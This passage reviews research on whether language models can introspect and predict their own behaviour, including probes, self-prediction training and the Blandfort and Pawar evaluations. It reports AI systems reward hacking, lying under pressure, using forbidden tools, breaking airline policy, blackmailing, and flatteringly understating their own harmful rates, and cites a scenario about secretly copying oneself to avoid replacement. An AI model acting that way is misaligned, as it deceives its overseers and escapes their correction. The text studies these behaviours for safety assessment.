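If passing a test is evidence for access, failing it must be evidence against access, though the two needn't be equally strong. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a model with access would pass a test close to its training with probability 0.8, and one with only learned correlations would pass with probability 0.6. Passing multiplies the odds of access by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. On a test further from its training, suppose the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05. Passing would multiply the odds by 6, but failing multiplies them by 0.7/0.95, or 0.74. Passing the near test and failing the far one therefore leaves the odds almost unchanged, because 1.33 × 0.74 is about 0.98. This seems roughly right for the transfer results in *Looking Inward*, leaving aside the comparison with other models.

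That comparison isn't conclusive either. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that another model's failure to predict a fact doesn't prove that the fact can't be derived from the data. A better predictor, or a better way of training one, might succeed with the same data.

A more basic objection came up in the comments on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*. Suppose a model is asked what the second letter of its response would be if it were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. Fine-tuning may have taught it to ignore the hypothetical and work out the second letter of the next country. Its prediction would tend to match its behaviour because the same network picks the country both times, while another network would often pick a different one. On this view, the experiments test multi-step reasoning rather than introspection. The researchers replied that the model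 still has to perform an extra step, and that the result is a fact about the model that other models failed to learn from records of its behaviour. They were willing to call even this minimal strategy introspective.

Whether the shortcut deserves the name is partly a matter of definition, but it affects how well self-prediction generalises. It works when a question about the model can be rewritten as a question about the content of the prompt, as it can for letters, even numbers and multiple-choice options. "Would the user's opinion sway you?" can't be rewritten this way, and it is one of the questions on which self-prediction showed no advantage. This explains why a model could do well on six new datasets and gain almost nothing on other questions about itself. It doesn't explain why the models got "what is the third word of the answer?" wrong, since that question is easy to rewrite.

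The objector suggested that predictions about longer responses would be a better test. A model that knew it disliked violent films could predict that its review of one would be negative without simulating the review. One of the researchers answered that such self-knowledge might not be privileged, because another model with the same observations could learn about the trait too. So knowledge of general traits might generalise better than simulation but still fail the cross-prediction test for introspection.

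### Privileged access or similarity

The same discussion contained an analogy from statistics. If you split a dataset in two at random and fit a linear and a logistic regression to each half, the two linear models may well agree with each other more than either agrees with a logistic one, but that doesn't mean linear regression introspects. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, addressed this kind of objection experimentally. Because a model's advantage in predicting itself could simply reflect its similarity to itself, they compared models with nearly identical ones.

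They used 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same model that differed only in their random starting weights. There was no fine-tuning. In one experiment, each model faced pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Its actual preference was the difference in the log-probabilities it assigned to them,

D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

Song and colleagues measured each model's reported preference, Q, by asking it which of two sentences was better and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers. They then correlated each model's Q with every model's D, including its own.

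The models' answers matched their own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of nearly identical models. Correlations for pairs of unrelated models were only about 0.03 lower, and no pair's correlation exceeded 0.25. The result was the same when the models chose the better next word for Wikipedia text, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The models did well on both grammar and ordinary text, so confusion about the questions alone doesn't explain the result.

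Song and colleagues also used regression to look for a self-advantage beyond what similarity predicts. That test could miss real access. Suppose a model's reported preference is just a noisy reading of its own actual preference, with a correlation of ρ between them. If the noise is unrelated to any model's preferences, then for any other model B,

corr(Q_A, D_B) = ρ · corr(D_A, D_B).

When B is A itself, the correlation is ρ, which lies on the same straight line as the others. The regression would therefore show no special effect for self-pairs, even though A's answers come entirely from its own preferences. Comparing A with a twin is a cleaner test but needs great precision, because with ρ at 0.25 and a similarity of 0.9, the expected difference is only 0.025.

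After adjusting for similarity, however, a model's answers matched the probabilities of less closely related models slightly better than its own. This doesn't quite fit the noisy-reading account, and is more like what we would expect if the answers drew on a general knowledge of English that all the models share.

The null result doesn't contradict the main finding of Binder and colleagues, whose models also showed little sign of self-knowledge before fine-tuning. Song and colleagues allow that other settings, such as larger commercial models, might give a positive result. But they add an alternative explanation for the self-advantage after fine-tuning, which is that a model is more similar to itself than to other models. *Looking Inward* didn't rule this out by comparing nearly identical models. Its closest pair was GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which have the same developer. GPT-4o trailed GPT-4 by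 13.7 points in predicting GPT-4, and trailed Llama by 16.7 points in predicting Llama. If similarity explained the whole self-advantage, those gaps might have differed more. But Binder and colleagues had chosen models that behave differently on these tasks, so GPT-4 and GPT-4o may not have been very similar on them.

Lindsey describes the earlier results on self-prediction as suggestive of introspection, but notes that most of these studies did not examine the network's internals. For a model's description of its internal state to count as introspection, Lindsey requires it to be accurate, to depend causally on that state, and to do so without passing through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state as its own, rather than merely put it into words. The ban on written reasoning satisfies the third condition. GPT-4o's predictions partly followed a change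 in its behaviour, which gives some indirect support for causal dependence. The accuracy scores don't test the last condition, and a model could use the shortcut about the next country without meeting it.

### Evidence from explanations

More recent evidence for privileged access comes from models' explanations of their answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which stronger public models have since overtaken. A second model then predicted how the first would judge a similar case that differed in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

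gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent across the 18 models.

To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. They compared the gains for the three strongest models in each family:

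| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation (%) | Gain from another model's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

A model's own explanation was always more useful than an outsider's, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. Some of this advantage could come from written reasoning that only the model had access to. But the Gemma 3 models don't produce such reasoning and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest of the five.

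Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged self-knowledge, but their comparison is open to the objection that Song's group raised. They took the substitute explanations only from other model families, which left out the models most similar to the one being explained. Two models that agree about one patient may weigh age and cholesterol quite differently, and an explanation from a more similar model might have been just as useful as the model's own. The task also differs from self-prediction, since the model explains an answer it has given and a different model makes the prediction.

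Even if privileged access accounts for the whole difference, the difference is small. Another model's explanation gave 88 to 95 per cent of the gain from the model's own. Any privileged access also didn't prevent serious errors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, saying it followed a principle of not intervening, but it swerved when the men and women swapped places. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

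None of these studies combined the two comparisons that would separate privileged access from similarity. Song and colleagues had near-twins but didn't train them to predict anything, while Binder and colleagues did train their models but had no near-twins. One could take two versions of an open model that differ only in their starting weights, fine-tune both on records of the first version's behaviour, and have both predict that behaviour. Testing them on some properties absent from the training would also show whether any advantage of the first version survives a change in the question, which the original held-out datasets couldn't show.

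## Why long responses are hard to foresee

After training, the models in *Looking Inward* could often predict the second character of a short answer, but not the tone of a film review. The self-simulation hypothesis could explain both results.

### Self-simulation in one forward pass

A language model's network is a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers that the previous one computed, and the last layer's output gives the scores for the next token. Binder and colleagues speculate that a model predicting itself uses these layers in two stages. In their example, the model is asked what the second character of its output would be if it completed "Near the summits of Mount". Earlier layers would work out the likely completion, "Fuji", as they would if the model were completing the sentence, and later layers would then extract the "u".

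Both stages have to fit into one forward pass, because the model answers without writing anything first. This is feasible when predicting a one-word response, which itself takes only about one forward pass to produce. But in a story, the heroine's name may depend on whether the model chose a castle or a school as the opening setting forty tokens earlier. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so writing a 200-token story takes 6,400 layers of sequential computation, while a self-prediction has only 32. A longer question allows more parallel computation but adds no sequential layers.

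Binder and colleagues asked models to predict three properties of longer responses: the sentiment of a film review (given basic information about the film), the name of a story's main character, and the number of words in a response. Most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues left these properties out of their main tests and released them as challenges for future models. Self-simulation would also explain why GPT-4o did so badly at predicting the third word of its answers, since that word depends on the first two.

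*Me, Myself, and π* reports better results for words near the start of a response. Without fine-tuning, ten models predicted the k-th word of their response to an open-ended request with 38 to 60 per cent accuracy. However, the scores pool the first word with later ones, and the paper gives the range of k as 1 to 10 in one place and 1 to 3 in another. The scores therefore don't show how quickly accuracy falls for later words.

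### Exact wording and coarse properties

Suppose a model predicts each token of its response correctly with probability 0.95, provided it has predicted all the earlier ones correctly. The probability that it predicts an entire response of n tokens is then 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.86 for 3 tokens, 0.36 for 20 and about 0.00004 for 200.

So the model can't recite a long response in advance, but it doesn't need to. Only the property g has to match. If ŷ is the response the model foresees and y is the one it writes, then

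P(g(ŷ) = g(y)) ≥ P(ŷ = y),

and the left side can be close to 1 when the right side is close to 0. A review can call a film dull, tedious or lifeless and be negative each time. As a rough guide, if only five of the 200 tokens affect the property, the model gets all five right with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.77.

The arithmetic therefore explains the failure on names better than it explains the failure on tone. The models may have failed on tone partly because the baseline was hard to beat, as it would be if they praised nearly every film.

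### What the network contains before the first token

Researchers can check whether a network already contains information about its response by training a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from the network's internal activity. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on the activity of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probe was trained to predict which answer the model would choose after writing an explanation. It gave a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold, set so that such predictions were right at least 90 per cent of the time on separate data.

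Using the probe's prediction when it was confident, and running the model otherwise, cut computation by 65 per cent on average across 27 datasets and lowered task accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. When Ashok and May tested probes on datasets they had not been trained on, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points on average. A probe for predicting refusals, tested on a mix of malicious and harmless requests, was confident in 83 per cent of cases and right in over 90 per cent of those.

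This is good evidence that some information about the outcome is present early, but not that the network simulates the explanation. Llama could have answered most of these questions without explaining anything, so the probes may only detect the answer Llama was already likely to give. The probes did slightly worse when responses were longer, and were barely better than chance at predicting whether an answer would be wrong.

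Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested properties closer to those that Binder and colleagues' models had failed to predict. Their probes predicted the length of a response and the animal that would appear in a story, among other things, and did better than chance even on datasets not used to train them. But the "story" was a one-sentence continuation of a given opening, and the probe had to distinguish only four kinds of animal, which is much easier than predicting the heroine of a full story.

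Probes are much worse at predicting exact wording. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that probes clearly beat chance only for the next token. Together, these results suggest that the network holds a rough outline of some responses but not the text itself.

### Absent, unreportable or random

A self-prediction can fail for three reasons. The network may lack the necessary information when it answers. It may have the information, but in a form it can't turn into an answer. Or the outcome may be random, in which case no predictor can be reliably right.

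Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured how much of the difficulty is randomness. They had Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems at temperature 0.7 and compared several ways of predicting the length of its solutions:

| Basis of the prediction | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| The median length over all problems | 58.7 |
| The prompt's length and wording | 50.5 |
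| The network's activity at the end of the prompt | 42.3 |
| The median of nine other solutions to the same problem | 34.8 |

Predicting length from nine other solutions to the same problem still left an error of 34.8 tokens, so more than half of the original 58.7 comes from chance. The probe's error was 16.4 tokens lower than the median's, and the prompt's surface features could account for half of that reduction. The remaining 7.5-token gap between the probe and the last row reflects information that was absent or that this simple probe couldn't extract.

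These figures probably overstate how well the probe works, because Merzouk and colleagues discarded responses that hadn't finished within 1,024 tokens, including more than 30 per cent of those in a dataset of long reasoning problems. A second kind of probe, which estimated the remaining length at every token, also had trouble with unfamiliar data. When they trained it on one natural-language dataset and tested it on another, it beat the test dataset's median in only 29 of 44 cases. Even with direct access to a network's activity, then, these probes still had trouble generalising out of distribution.

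Randomness can't explain much of the failure in *Looking Inward*, because the models there responded at temperature 0. It may explain some, since OpenAI's models weren't fully deterministic even at that setting. Long responses contain more points where two tokens have almost equal scores, and at each one a tiny numerical difference can change which token the model picks and everything after it.

Some evidence suggests that models contain information about the length of their responses that they cannot report. Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate how many tokens their answers would take. Estimates from models without assistant training had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most assistant models did only slightly better, although probes predicted the lengths well. The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on many of the model's responses, while the models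 were given at most a few examples. Still, the models that Binder and colleagues tested also failed to predict response length.

One possible reason is that the network may work out its response only in the last few layers, leaving too few to extract a property from it. Dong and colleagues found that their probes predicted the story's animal best from late layers. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) found that a model described its learned preferences more accurately when training stored them in earlier layers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because length was easiest to predict from the middle layers and the models still couldn't report it.

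### Whether the model has planned anything

A probe that predicts a model's future tokens doesn't prove that the model has planned its response. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, though the task needs no planning. Hanna and Ameisen count something as a plan only if the network's representation of a future word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the text leading up to it.

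Hanna and Ameisen found simple plans in Qwen3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version already represents "accountant" internally, which leads it to write "an" rather than "a". When they suppressed these representations, the models became worse at choosing "an". The evidence of planning was weaker in rhyming couplets. When they changed the representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models rhymed with the new sound about 40 per cent of the time, but the words before the rhyme didn't lead into it any better. Planning several tokens ahead was rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

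Planning increased with size in these models, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so they may plan further ahead. But size alone may not be enough. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that a network can hold strong information about a future rhyme without having a single place where that information controls what the model writes. Whether such a place forms seems to depend on architecture as well as scale.

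If a model hasn't settled on a story's ending when it is asked to predict it, it has no ending to report. It might still predict the ending from its habits, such as usually writing happy endings. Lindsey suggests that models predict themselves well because they have access to their own learned abstractions, and using these need not involve simulating a response. This kind of knowledge would be more useful for predicting a story's tone than for predicting its characters' names.

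### Failures on short responses

If length were the main obstacle, models should do well when the relevant part of the response is short. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) tested 15 models without training any of them to predict its own behaviour, and most did poorly.

In one test, a model listed five words it associated with a target word. In a separate session, it had to say which of several candidate words were on its list. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63 per cent of the time. Most candidates weren't on the lists, so always answering "no" would have scored above the 50 per cent that Ezra and colleagues use as the baseline for guessing, and might have beaten o4-mini.

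Another test asked models whether they would answer about 1,000 requests, some of them harmful. Self-simulation should work well here, because a refusal usually shows in the first sentence. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32 per cent of the time. That is worse than guessing, which suggests a consistent mistake rather than a lack of information, although badly formatted answers also counted as wrong. Nearly all the models erred mainly by predicting a refusal and then answering, perhaps because they relied on a general idea of how cautious AI assistants are. The information needed to predict refusals may have been present in the models, since Ashok and May's probes predicted refusals well in a different model. The scores aren't fully reliable, because each model also judged whether its own response counted as an answer.

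Conversely, *Me, Myself, and π* describes an apparent success on long responses. Models faced ethical dilemmas with two options, and reasoned in writing before giving each option a probability. Without reasoning, they then had to forecast those probabilities. The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q),

where p is the distribution after reasoning and q is the forecast. It is 0 when the two are the same. GPT-5.2's forecasts were much closer to its reasoned answers than its snap answers were, and the paper concludes that the model has access to its long-term behaviour.

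A simpler explanation is that the forecasts were more cautious. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 80 per cent after reasoning. A snap answer of 5 per cent has a divergence of 1.91, whereas an uninformative forecast of 50 per cent has a divergence of 0.19. Hedging alone could make a forecast look much better than a snap answer. Comparing the forecasts with a constant forecast of 50 per cent would help to rule this out.

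The paper's study of Qwen3-32B doesn't suggest that the model forecasts by simulating its reasoning either. Forecasts and snap answers diverged at layer 60 of 64, where the model spread its attention (the weight given to each earlier token) more evenly when forecasting. Copying this pattern into the snap-answer run reproduced 23.9 per cent of the difference between the two. The paper conjectures that spreading attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the forecast would be a better snap judgement and needn't involve simulating the reasoning.

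### Writing a draft first

If the models could reason in writing before predicting, the number of layers would no longer be an obstacle, because each token of a drafted response gets its own forward pass. But the draft may differ from the real response, since the model writes it in a different context. Above temperature 0, the draft is also only one of many responses the model might give.

Suppose 80 per cent of a model's reviews of a certain film are negative. Even if the model drafts a review from the same distribution, the draft matches the tone of the next review with probability only 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Always predicting "negative" would be right 80 per cent of the time. Taking the majority of five drafts raises the accuracy to about 77 per cent, but requires the model to write five reviews to predict one.

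Reasoning models don't necessarily use their reasoning this way. In a third test, Ezra and colleagues had models rank four exam questions by how difficult they would find them. They measured difficulty by whether the model answered correctly and how many tokens it used. Four reasoning models ordered 68.3 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 68.7 per cent for four comparable models without reasoning, although the reasoning models were better at answering the questions.

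### Tasks with tools

In a task with tools, a model drafting its response in advance also has to guess what the tools will return. A model fixing a bug might know exactly how it would react to each possible test result and still not know which result it will get. If it guessed each of 20 tool results correctly with probability 0.9, it would foresee the whole sequence with probability 0.12. This overstates the difficulty, as the arithmetic for tokens does, because many sequences may lead to the same outcome. But self-prediction training still can't teach a model the contents of a file it hasn't seen.

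For long responses, the sensible target is a distribution of outcomes over repeated runs. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) applies this approach to models that write long chains of reasoning. Estimating the distribution directly takes dozens to hundreds of runs per prompt, each requiring thousands of forward passes. The paper's method does these runs once to produce training data, then trains a separate forecaster to estimate properties such as how consistent the model would be across reruns. The forecaster's input includes one complete run, whereas a self-prediction is made before any run.

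## What models say they would do, compared with what they do

Models also predict themselves badly on short responses to questions they can see in full, where length and randomness can't explain the errors. One reason is that their predictions seem to describe AI assistants in general rather than the particular model answering. Another is that a description of a situation leaves out much of what drives behaviour in it.

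### Testing whose behaviour an answer describes

In September 2026 Blandfort and Pawar reported how models' accounts of their own behaviour compared with measured rates. In their main tests they gave the models no training in self-prediction. Their nine evaluations measured how often a model:

- answers exam questions correctly (Capability);
- gives up a correct answer when the user insists on another (Sycophancy);
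- picks an exam option it believes is wrong because that option carries the most points (Reward hacking);
- asserts something it believes is false when its instructions press it to (MASK);
- uses a forbidden tool as pressure mounts (PropensityBench);
- makes a booking change that an airline's policy forbids (τ² policy), or hands the customer over to a human (τ² transfer);
- grants a loan, a job or parole to one applicant more often than to another who differs in age, sex or race (DiscrimEval);
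- resorts to blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die (Agentic misalignment).

The study tested nine models. Six were small or mid-sized, and the other three were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without written reasoning, which made twelve entries in total. Blandfort and Pawar chose their prompts using one set of conditions, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the models' predictions once on a separate set. Nine of their 13 expectations held, one held in part and three failed. The scores below are correlations between predicted and measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations.

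| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, from a similar description | +0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given its own measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Another model's answer about it, given the same measured rates | +0.28 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test items | +0.24 |
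| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same items | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same items (averaged) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | +0.53 |

More information helped, but asking the model about itself never beat the matching control.

The simplest control changes only the subject of the question. Given the exact items, a model predicts either what "you" would do or what "capable AI agents in general" would do. If models have information specific to themselves, asking about "you" should give better predictions. Those predictions were slightly worse, by 0.03, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better.

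Equal scores on the two questions don't necessarily show that a model lacks knowledge of its own behaviour, because it might answer the general question by working out what it would do itself. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the surrounding text in the third person, so that nothing before the question said "you", and the two questions still scored about the same (+0.37 and +0.38 with the items in view). But they left the items unchanged. In a side test on exam accuracy, a model predicting another model by name gave answers that fitted its own scores (+0.28) better than the other model's (+0.21), apparently because reading the exam questions led it to try them.

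A stronger control is to test whether a model's answers predict its own behaviour better than they predict other models' behaviour. If the answers reflect self-knowledge, they should do so however the question is worded. When models were given the exact items, their answers correlated at +0.27 with their own behaviour and at +0.25 with other models' behaviour, a difference of only 0.02.

The comparison with other models' answers about themselves is weaker evidence against self-prediction than it looks, because averaging removes noise. Suppose eight models' answers each correlate at 0.25 with the target model's behaviour and at 0.5 with one another. Their average then correlates with the target's behaviour at 0.25 × √(8/(1 + 7 × 0.5)), or about 0.33, even though no single model predicts that behaviour better than the target does. That is close to the +0.35 in the table. Still, the result shows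 that asking other models about themselves predicts a model's behaviour about as well as asking the model itself.

Models also showed no advantage in predicting from their own records. Given some of a model's measured rates, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the rest better than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4 might just be a better reader, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read one another's records. Predictions scored +0.24 from a model's own record and +0.25 from another model's.

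Other models' measured behaviour serves to separate what models share from what distinguishes them. It is not a fair rival to a model's own predictions, because it draws on real measurements that the questions don't provide. After accounting for it, a model's answers from a description added nothing reliable to the prediction of its behaviour, while its answers from the exact items added a little (a partial correlation of +0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20). Even this small gain could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

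### A general picture of AI assistants

Blandfort and Pawar propose that models answer from a general picture of how AI assistants behave. Pretraining includes plenty of text about AI assistants, but neither pretraining nor later training normally rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. The models' answers fit this explanation. On DiscrimEval, the smaller models' self-reports correlated at +0.74 with one another but at only +0.35 with each model's own behaviour. When the models were given a description and asked how often they would misuse a tool in PropensityBench, they all said never, in every condition.

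A model that predicts its own behaviour from a general picture of how language models behave will be right only where it behaves like other models. Even an ordinary prompt can be out-of-distribution for such a predictor, if the model responds to it differently from other assistants.

To see where self-knowledge could have helped, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the behaviour in each evaluation is specific to one model. If r is the correlation between a model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the noise ceiling, then

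model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)².

The share is 0.04 if other models' behaviour predicts a model at 98 per cent of the ceiling, and 0.97 if it predicts the model at 17 per cent.

| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Own answers, given the items | Answers about AI agents, given the items | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | about 0.04 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Reward hacking | about 0.10 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
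| Sycophancy | intermediate | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| MASK | intermediate | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
| PropensityBench | 0.62 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| τ² transfer | 0.69 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| DiscrimEval | 0.76 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| τ² policy | about 0.97 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

On Capability and Reward hacking, there is almost nothing model-specific to know, so the lack of a self-advantage there is weak evidence about self-knowledge. Other models' behaviour predicts reward hacking almost perfectly, yet the models' answers about AI agents reach only +0.38, so their general picture of AI agents is also inaccurate.

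Failure is more informative where the share is large, but the most extreme figure needs caution. That figure, the τ² policy correlation of −0.09 with other models, rests on seven conditions. The correlation was +0.32 on the separate conditions that Blandfort and Pawar used to choose prompts. The airline tasks are also long interactions, and the models saw only the opening of each.

DiscrimEval is the cleanest test, because each decision is short, the models saw all the relevant text, and most of the variation is specific to one model. The question about "you" and the question about AI agents scored the same on it. DiscrimEval is also where a model's own answers added some information beyond other models' behaviour (a partial correlation of +0.15), so a small amount of self-knowledge is still possible. The estimated shares of variation specific to one model are rough, because they depend on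 which models are in the study and include variation that no model could report.

### Flattering answers

Asking a model about "you" rather than about AI agents in general consistently makes its answer more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models answering from a description predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. When they could see the exact items, the difference was 9 percentage points. On Capability, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it describes the data rather than confirming a prediction.

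The 15 points are the average difference between the models' answers about themselves and their answers about AI agents, not the error in either. On Reward hacking, the models' answers about themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their answers about AI agents were 31 points too high, so the more flattering answers were also more accurate. That evaluation has the largest difference, and the average over the other five is about 11 points.

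Across all the evaluations, models answering from a description put their own rates an average of 19 points below the measured rates, and 42 points below on PropensityBench. Asking them about AI agents in general reduced the average understatement to 7 points. It didn't reduce the typical size of the errors, which was 27 points for the general question and 25 when they were asked about themselves.

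If the models had accurate information about their real rates but did not report it, a different question might elicit it. Blandfort and Pawar used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, asking the model only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimate of its rate without requiring an open admission. These estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. On PropensityBench, asking in slang and adding that models do this sort of thing all the time stopped one model's denials and produced a correlation of about +0.47, but the same prompt failed on the other models.

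Some models denied a behaviour more strongly when told exactly what the evaluation measured. One Gemini model's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75 per cent to 0 once the prompt described the behaviour as picking the wrong answer for points. So the models suppress some answers, but getting past the suppression rarely produces accurate ones. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

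### Larger models and everyday habits

Stronger models were not detectably better than smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour. On the four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the direct self-reports of Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17. When given the exact items, the stronger models scored +0.36 and the smaller models +0.32. The stronger models' predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

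These results neither establish nor rule out improvement. Across the twelve entries, accuracy on exam questions correlated at +0.48 with the accuracy of self-reports. With so few entries, this could be chance (p ≈ 0.12) or a real trend. Today's best public models might do better, as might models given more written reasoning, since Blandfort and Pawar used little or none.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, ran 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 86 everyday tasks. They recorded 23 habits that are neither good nor bad, such as whether a model asks the user questions before answering and what it does when requirements conflict. Each model had stable habits that it could in principle describe. A profile built from a tenth of the tasks was closest to the same model's profile on the remaining tasks about 80 per cent of the time. Fourteen of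 the models then answered multiple-choice questions about their usual behaviour. Their answers matched their most common behaviour on 50.9 per cent of the habits, compared with 33.3 per cent for random guessing. Scores ranged from 34.8 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

Beating random guessing doesn't show that the models know themselves, because any two models' profiles overlapped by 80 per cent on average. A description of the typical assistant might have matched just as often, but the study didn't test this.

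Personality questionnaires predict behaviour even less well. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) derived six traits, such as how much an agent plans, from 27,803 records of agents at work. The average absolute correlation between these traits and the models' scores on a questionnaire designed for people was only 0.11. This is weaker evidence than a failure to predict a specific, named behaviour, because a question about extraversion has little to do with anything an agent does while fixing software.

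### Described and real situations

A model usually predicts its own behaviour from a description of a situation, but the situations in which it acts are much messier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that this difference undermines the common practice of judging a model's safety from its answers to short scenarios.

Such assessments assume that a model's answers carry over when it works as an agent, with software (a scaffold) connecting it to tools, memory and a flow of information. They also assume that behaviour carries over from one real situation to the next. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young focus on the move from model to agent because they think researchers have neglected it. They argue that the two settings differ in four ways.

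A model asked what it would do receives different input from a model in the actual situation. In one example, a questionnaire tells the model that the company will replace it tomorrow, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it will. A working agent would find the news in one email, among a fire safety policy, a directory of files and messages about lunch, and nobody would tell it that it faced a moral choice.

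The available actions also differ, since the questionnaire offers two options while an agent acts through many small steps, each of which can look harmless. What the agent does at one step then affects the situation it faces at the next. Finally, the scaffold changes how the model processes information, by prompting it to plan and giving it access to earlier notes. The questionnaire answers would carry over only if the behaviour stayed the same despite all four differences.

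An answer might still be informative in two ways. The description might put the model into the same internal state as the real situation would, so that its answer is the behaviour itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think this unlikely, because small changes in wording often change what models do. Alternatively, the model might recognise the difference between the description and the real situation, and predict what it would do in the real one. They say this second route, self-prediction, requires the model both to have the information and to report it.

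Current models may lack the information they need to predict their own behaviour. A model's pretraining text can't contain records of its behaviour, because the model didn't exist when people wrote it, and later training does little to teach it to predict itself. To say what it would do in a described situation, the model would also have to estimate how often it would act in a certain way across all the real situations that fit the description, including the rare ones in which most of the harm might occur.

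More capable models might overcome these difficulties, but they might not report what they know. They may say what users want to hear, or deceive them in pursuit of some goal. They may also be playing a character who wouldn't know the answer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that nobody should use such answers to measure an agent's safety without first checking them against what agents do. They call their case preliminary and its main assumption an open empirical question.

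Some of their evidence is irrelevant because it shows that scaffolds change what a model can do, not what it chooses to do. For example, they cite a scaffold that raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7 to 74 per cent. They also cite more relevant studies, including some in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents.

In Blandfort and Pawar's results, incomplete descriptions explain only part of the failure. Replacing the description with the exact items raised the average correlation from +0.04 to +0.24. Explaining how the evaluation worked, without showing the items, brought no improvement. But even with the exact items on the single-turn evaluations, where they fully define the situation, the models' answers weren't specifically about themselves.

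They also considered whether the models' answers were correct for a different situation from the one in the evaluation. To test this, they had another model write new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured the models' behaviour in those. If the answers had been about such scenarios, they should have fitted the new measurements better than the original ones, but they did so only on DiscrimEval.

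### Commitments and conduct

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, asked three open models how they would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to break it. They then gave the models a workplace case with several options and challenged their choice. A separate model rated the strength of the promise in each answer from 1 to 5, and every promise scored at least 4. After the challenge, the models broke the policy in 6.2, 2.9 and 5.5 per cent of runs, even though their instructions described rules as non-negotiable.

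In single cases, the promise "I will comply" was right at least 93.8 per cent of the time, but always guessing the most common answer would have been just as accurate. Every model made the same promise every time, so no one could use the promises to tell which model was most likely to break the rules, or when. Someone relying on them would have missed that Gemma4-31B broke the policy significantly less often than the other two models.

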